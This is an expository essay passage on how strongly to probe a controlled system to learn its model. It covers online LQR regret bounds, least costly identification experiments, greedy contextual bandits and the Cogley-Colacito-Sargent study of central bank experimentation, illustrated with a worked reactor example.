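Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T over a run of T steps, and that simple random probing attains this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Others had conjectured that logarithmic regret was possible. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

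The proof relies on pairs of systems that, like the old and new reactors, produce the same data under the ordinary controller. The reactors' values of b differ by 0.5, but Simchowitz and Foster use much smaller differences. Leaving out constants, suppose the difference Δ is 1/T^(1/4), or about 0.032 for a million steps. The best controllers for the two systems differ in proportion to Δ, and using the wrong one adds a loss of about Δ² per step, or 1,000 over the run. A learner can avoid this loss only by finding out which system it has, which takes pushes whose squares add up to about 1/Δ², also 1,000. The loss from probing is proportional to that sum, so the learner loses about √T whether it probes or not.

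The method that achieves this rate works in blocks, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each block, the learner refits the model and computes the best controller for it. During the block, the learner adds random noise to that controller's actions. For a system with one state variable and one input, the variance of the noise is about 1/√τ in a block of τ steps, so it falls from 0.03 in a block of 1,000 steps to 0.001 in a block of a million.

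This schedule balances the regret from probing against the regret from errors. Probing with variance s for τ steps adds about sτ to the regret. It leaves a squared error of about 1/(sτ) along the hidden line, which adds about 1/s over another τ steps. The two are equal when s is 1/√τ. Errors in other directions add only about log T, because the system's own noise reveals them without a probe.

Random probing is not always this efficient. If a robot can reach an informative state only by choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, random choices will get it there about once in a million attempts. In a linear system, by contrast, a push gives information about b whatever state the system is in. The theorem also requires an initial controller that keeps the system stable.

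An engineer who knows how long the system will run may do better by probing hard at the start. In simulations of two problems, *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization* (2022) found lower regret with a single early burst than with the strategy previously considered best, which was a probe shrinking as 1/√t in one problem and no deliberate probing in the other. In a simpler problem without dynamics, *Regret Minimization in Scalar, Static, Non-linear Optimization Problems* (2024) found about 12% lower regret with a random early burst than with no deliberate probing, and a burst that took only two values did better still. But calculating the best burst requires knowing the parameters it is meant to reveal, and the calculated burst may exceed the system's limits.

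All of these schedules assume that the system stays the same. If the variance of the reactor's pushes shrank as 1/√t, a change from the old reactor to the new one would take about 56,000 steps to detect if it happened at step one million, and about 550,000 if it happened at step 100 million. An operator who wants to know whether the model is still true can't let the variance keep shrinking.

### Paying only for the accuracy needed

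Much of the earlier work on experiment design was about how accurate a model an engineer could get from a probe of limited power. In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) instead fix the required accuracy and look for the least costly experiment that achieves it.

Their engineer wants to replace an unsatisfactory controller. The engineer adds a probing signal while the old controller is running, fits a model to the data, and designs the new controller from the model. The data also determine an uncertainty region around the model, which contains the true system with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The experiment is good enough if the new controller would meet its specification for every system in this region. Among the experiments that pass this test, Bombois and colleagues minimise

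cost = α₁ × (added variance of the output) + α₂ × (added variance of the input)

where the engineer chooses the weights α₁ and α₂. The engineer can vary the length of the experiment and the probe's power at each frequency. The cheapest probe concentrates its power at the frequencies that give the most useful information for the disturbance they cause.

In the reactor, N steps of random pushes with variance s give an estimate of b with a standard error of 1/√(sN). A standard error of 0.1 takes 400 steps if the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.5, or 10,000 steps if it is 0.1. A standard error of 0.2 takes a quarter as many steps in either case. Bombois and colleagues would choose the long, gentle experiment if the main concern is the disturbance at each step, and the short, strong one if the main concern is time.

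Sometimes a model's parameters can be estimated accurately enough without a probe, which Bombois and colleagues call costless identification. It requires a long enough wait and a suitable controller, such as the delayed one from the second section, u(t) = −0.4x(t−2). But installing that controller just to estimate b would raise the variance of the new reactor's temperature from 1.10 to about 10.2. Adding a probe to the ordinary controller could determine b just as accurately with a variance of 1.94.

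Bombois and colleagues assume that the true system has the same form as the model. Their formula for accuracy also depends on the true parameters, so in practice an engineer has to start with an initial estimate of them. The experiment disturbs the system only as much as is needed to estimate the model's parameters, so it may be too weak to reveal a fault outside the model, such as the jammed valve.

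### Wear

A probe's variance doesn't measure the mechanical wear that Cao and Wang warn about. Wear on a valve may depend mainly on how far the valve travels, in which case a low-variance probe can cause more wear than a high-variance one.

If the controller picks a push of +d or −d by coin flip at each step, the push changes by 2d half the time, which adds an average of about d to the valve's travel per step. Detecting the change in the reactor takes about 55.3/d² steps, so the whole test adds about 55.3/d units of travel. Pushes of 0.5 add about 110 units and pushes of 0.1 add about 550, although both tests cause the same total disturbance to the temperature.

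The engineer could also hold each push for ten steps before flipping the coin again. This gives just as much evidence against the model per step and cuts the added travel by 90%. But it raises the disturbance by about 73%, because the effects of successive pushes in the same direction add up.

### A rule for a system that can change

When a system can change at any time, the engineer has to decide how strong a continuing probe should be. The following calculation for the reactor illustrates the trade-off but is not an established design rule.

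Let s be the variance of the pushes, r the probability of a change at each step, and L the loss per step from relying on a false model. Probing costs ks per step, and the average detection delay is c/s. Each change therefore causes an average loss of Lc/s before the alarm, so the total cost per step is

ks + rLc/s

The first term rises with s and the second falls. The total is lowest when

s = √(rLc/k)

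and the two terms are then equal.

While the model is true, random pushes raise the reactor's average squared deviation by 0.275s, so k is 0.275. With an alarm level of 1,000, c is 55.3. Suppose a change occurs once every 100,000 steps on average, so r is 0.00001, and L is 10. For example, L would be about 10 if the controller had a 1 in 100,000 chance of dropping out at each step and a dropout in the changed plant caused a million units of damage. With these values, the best variance is about 0.14 and the average delay is about 390 steps.

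| Loss per step, L | Best push | Average delay (steps) | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 3,900 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 390 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 39 | 0.78 |

With L at 10, the total of 0.078 is about 7% of the reactor's ordinary squared deviation of 1.10.

The calculation assumes that the engineer knows what kind of change to look for, that the time between changes is long compared with the detection delay, that old evidence doesn't slow detection, and that the engineer corrects the model immediately after an alarm at no cost. It leaves out wear and control effort.

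It also assumes false alarms do no harm. With pushes of 0.38 and an alarm level of 1,000, a CuSum detector would raise a false alarm about every 70,000 steps, which is more often than the plant changes. Raising the alarm level to 100,000 would make false alarms about a hundred times rarer. The best push would rise only to 0.43, and the delay to about 500 steps.

### When the loss is unknown or irreversible

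Because of the square root, a moderate error in the estimate of L adds little to the total cost. If the true value of L is four times the engineer's estimate, the variance is half the optimal value and the total cost is 25% above the minimum. If the true value is 10,000 times the estimate, the total cost is 50 times the minimum.

Errors that large are possible because L can depend on events the operator has never seen. During ordinary operation, the false model raises the loss by only about 0.026 per step compared with the best controller for the changed plant. Almost all of the assumed loss of 10 comes from the possibility of a dropout. If the chance of a dropout were 1 in 10 million per step instead of 1 in 100,000, L would be close to 0.1.

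The rule also minimises an average, which makes sense only if the operator can recover from a loss. Suppose a dropout in the changed plant would destroy the reactor. With a delay of 390 steps, the chance of a dropout before the alarm is about 0.4% per change, or about 32% over 100 changes at the same risk.

An engineer who finds this unacceptable can limit the risk directly. Keeping the chance of a dropout before the alarm to 0.1% for each change requires an average delay of at most 100 steps, which means pushes of about 0.74, whatever the probing cost k. The probe may then need a separate safety check. The method of Naveed and colleagues, for example, allows a probe only if it is safe and within the mission's budget. If no safe probe is strong enough, the engineer has to make dropouts less likely or less harmful.

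### When natural variation is enough

One argument against deliberate probing is that the world often provides enough variation by itself. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) study a learner that sees some facts about each person, such as a medical record, before choosing an option for them. A greedy learner always chooses the option it currently expects to be best for that person. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with two options and enough variation among people, the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of people it chooses for, which is the slowest growth any learner can achieve.

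The condition, called covariate diversity, is that the people who get each option provide information about all of that option's parameters, however the learner currently divides people between the options. This guarantees that the learner keeps using both options. The condition fails if the model includes an effect that is the same for everyone, because a few unlucky results could then make the learner abandon one drug for every patient, as the shop abandoned the better price.

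To guard against this, Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploring and tests whether the data on each option are diverse enough for its estimates to improve at the best possible rate. If the data are not, it switches to an algorithm that explores. Bastani and colleagues also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues, in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of other bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

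These results are good evidence that routine exploration can be wasteful, but the theory assumes that the options' effects don't change. The reactor also shows that plentiful natural variation can still be the wrong kind, because 0.9x + u stays at zero however strong the noise is. Known changes in the target temperature or manual adjustments by the operator would break this pattern.

An engineer can measure how much useful variation ordinary operation provides by averaging (0.9x + u)² over each window of data. If the best variance is 0.14 and ordinary operation provides 0.10, the probe only has to supply the other 0.04. If the operator stops making adjustments, the engineer can strengthen the probe.

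Natural variation is especially valuable when the alternative is to experiment on people. Bastani and colleagues note that it may be unethical for a doctor to choose a treatment other than the one that seems best for the patient, and that showing a customer an unsuitable advertisement can drive them away permanently. The person in the experiment bears the harm, while later patients or the company get most of the benefit.

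Such experiments are nevertheless common. Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Experimentation*, observe that modern platforms often test treatments continuously, adding new ones when ready and removing those that perform badly. They provide statistical tests that limit false discoveries even if the experimenter decides what to add or remove as results arrive. These tests can make conclusions more reliable, but they don't settle whether participants should have a say in the experiment.

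### Should a central bank experiment?

Nobody can opt out of an experiment with their country's inflation rate. The economist Robert Lucas wrote in 1981 that large social experiments are "best admired at a distance". Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote in 1998 that you don't experiment on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) quote both men and estimate what a central bank would lose by following the two men's advice.

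The bank in their study doesn't know which of two models of the economy is true. In the Samuelson-Solow model, the bank can lower unemployment by planning higher inflation. In the Lucas model, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. Let U be the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, π the actual inflation rate, and v the rate that the bank planned and the public expected. Leaving out random shocks, the models are

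Samuelson-Solow: U(t) = 0.0023 + 0.797U(t−1) − 0.276π(t)

Lucas: U(t) = 0.0007 + 0.847U(t−1) − 0.249(π(t) − v(t−1))

Both models fit US data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well, but they imply different policies. If the Lucas model is true, the bank should always plan for zero inflation.

Cogley and colleagues compare a bank that considers what it will learn from its policy with one that also updates its beliefs but plans as though they will never change. The table shows how many quarters each bank takes to become at least 99% sure of the true model when unemployment starts at its natural rate.

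| True model | Initial probability of the true model | Median wait with experiments | Median wait without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson-Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |
| Samuelson-Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |

Across all the simulated cases, experiments shortened the median wait by about 10%, or two years. When the Lucas model was true, average inflation over ten years was in some cases about 40% higher without experiments. But experiments usually made inflation more volatile. In one case where the Samuelson-Solow model was true, they raised the standard deviation of inflation by 65% and lowered that of unemployment by only 3%.

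The overall benefit was small. In the published version, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) explain that random shocks already provide "ample unintentional experimentation".

That conclusion depends on the bank knowing the coefficients in both models exactly. If the bank always plans for zero inflation, v is zero and the two equations have the same form. The bank can then use the data to tell the models apart only by small differences in their coefficients, such as 0.797 and 0.847. A bank that had to estimate the coefficients could fit either model equally well forever, just as ordinary data can't separate a from b in the reactor. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that they have substantially understated the difficulty of learning if a real bank is unsure about more than which of two known models is right.

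Broader doubts also make good experiments harder to design, and Cogley and colleagues point out that many imperfect experiments would be worse than none. Their results therefore support Blinder and Lucas when ordinary policy already varies a lot. Experiments were more valuable to a bank that favoured the Lucas model, because it planned almost no inflation and so learned little from its ordinary policy.

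### A risk that grows unseen

The main argument for probing is that an untested model becomes less trustworthy over time, even if its predictions still look perfect. If the reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing at each step, the probability that it has changed since the last informative test is 1% after 1,000 steps, 10% after 10,000 and 63% after 100,000.

When L is 10, the best constant probe gives a total loss of 0.078 per step. After about 780 steps without a test, the expected loss per step from a hidden change exceeds that figure. An operator who never probes will eventually lose almost 10 per step on average, more than a hundred times the loss under the best constant probe.

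The operator may also be unable to estimate the rate of change without probing, because a plant with no recorded changes may have had several hidden ones. Maintenance records and tests of similar plants can provide a first estimate, but only if those plants age similarly.

### What the disagreement depends on

People can accept all of these calculations and still disagree about how much to probe, because they may have different systems in mind.

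| Question | Favours less probing | Favours more probing | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary actions vary independently of the state? | Yes, often | No, they follow a fixed rule | Measure the variation in each window of data |
| How often do changes occur that ordinary data would hide? | Rarely | Often | Run occasional strong tests and inspect similar systems |
| Does anyone rely on predictions for unusual actions? | No | Yes, in emergencies | List the decisions that use the model |
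| Can the operator undo the harm from a probe? | No | Yes | Examine the backup and test it separately |

The answers to the first question are opposite for the contextual bandit and the reactor, and the answer can also change for a single system. For example, replacing a human operator with an automatic controller may remove the irregular adjustments that had been testing the model, so a plant that needed no probe before the upgrade may need one afterwards.

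Some of the disagreement is ethical. Two economists could agree that an experiment would help a central bank learn two years sooner and make inflation more volatile, but still disagree about whether the bank may impose that volatility on people who can't refuse it.
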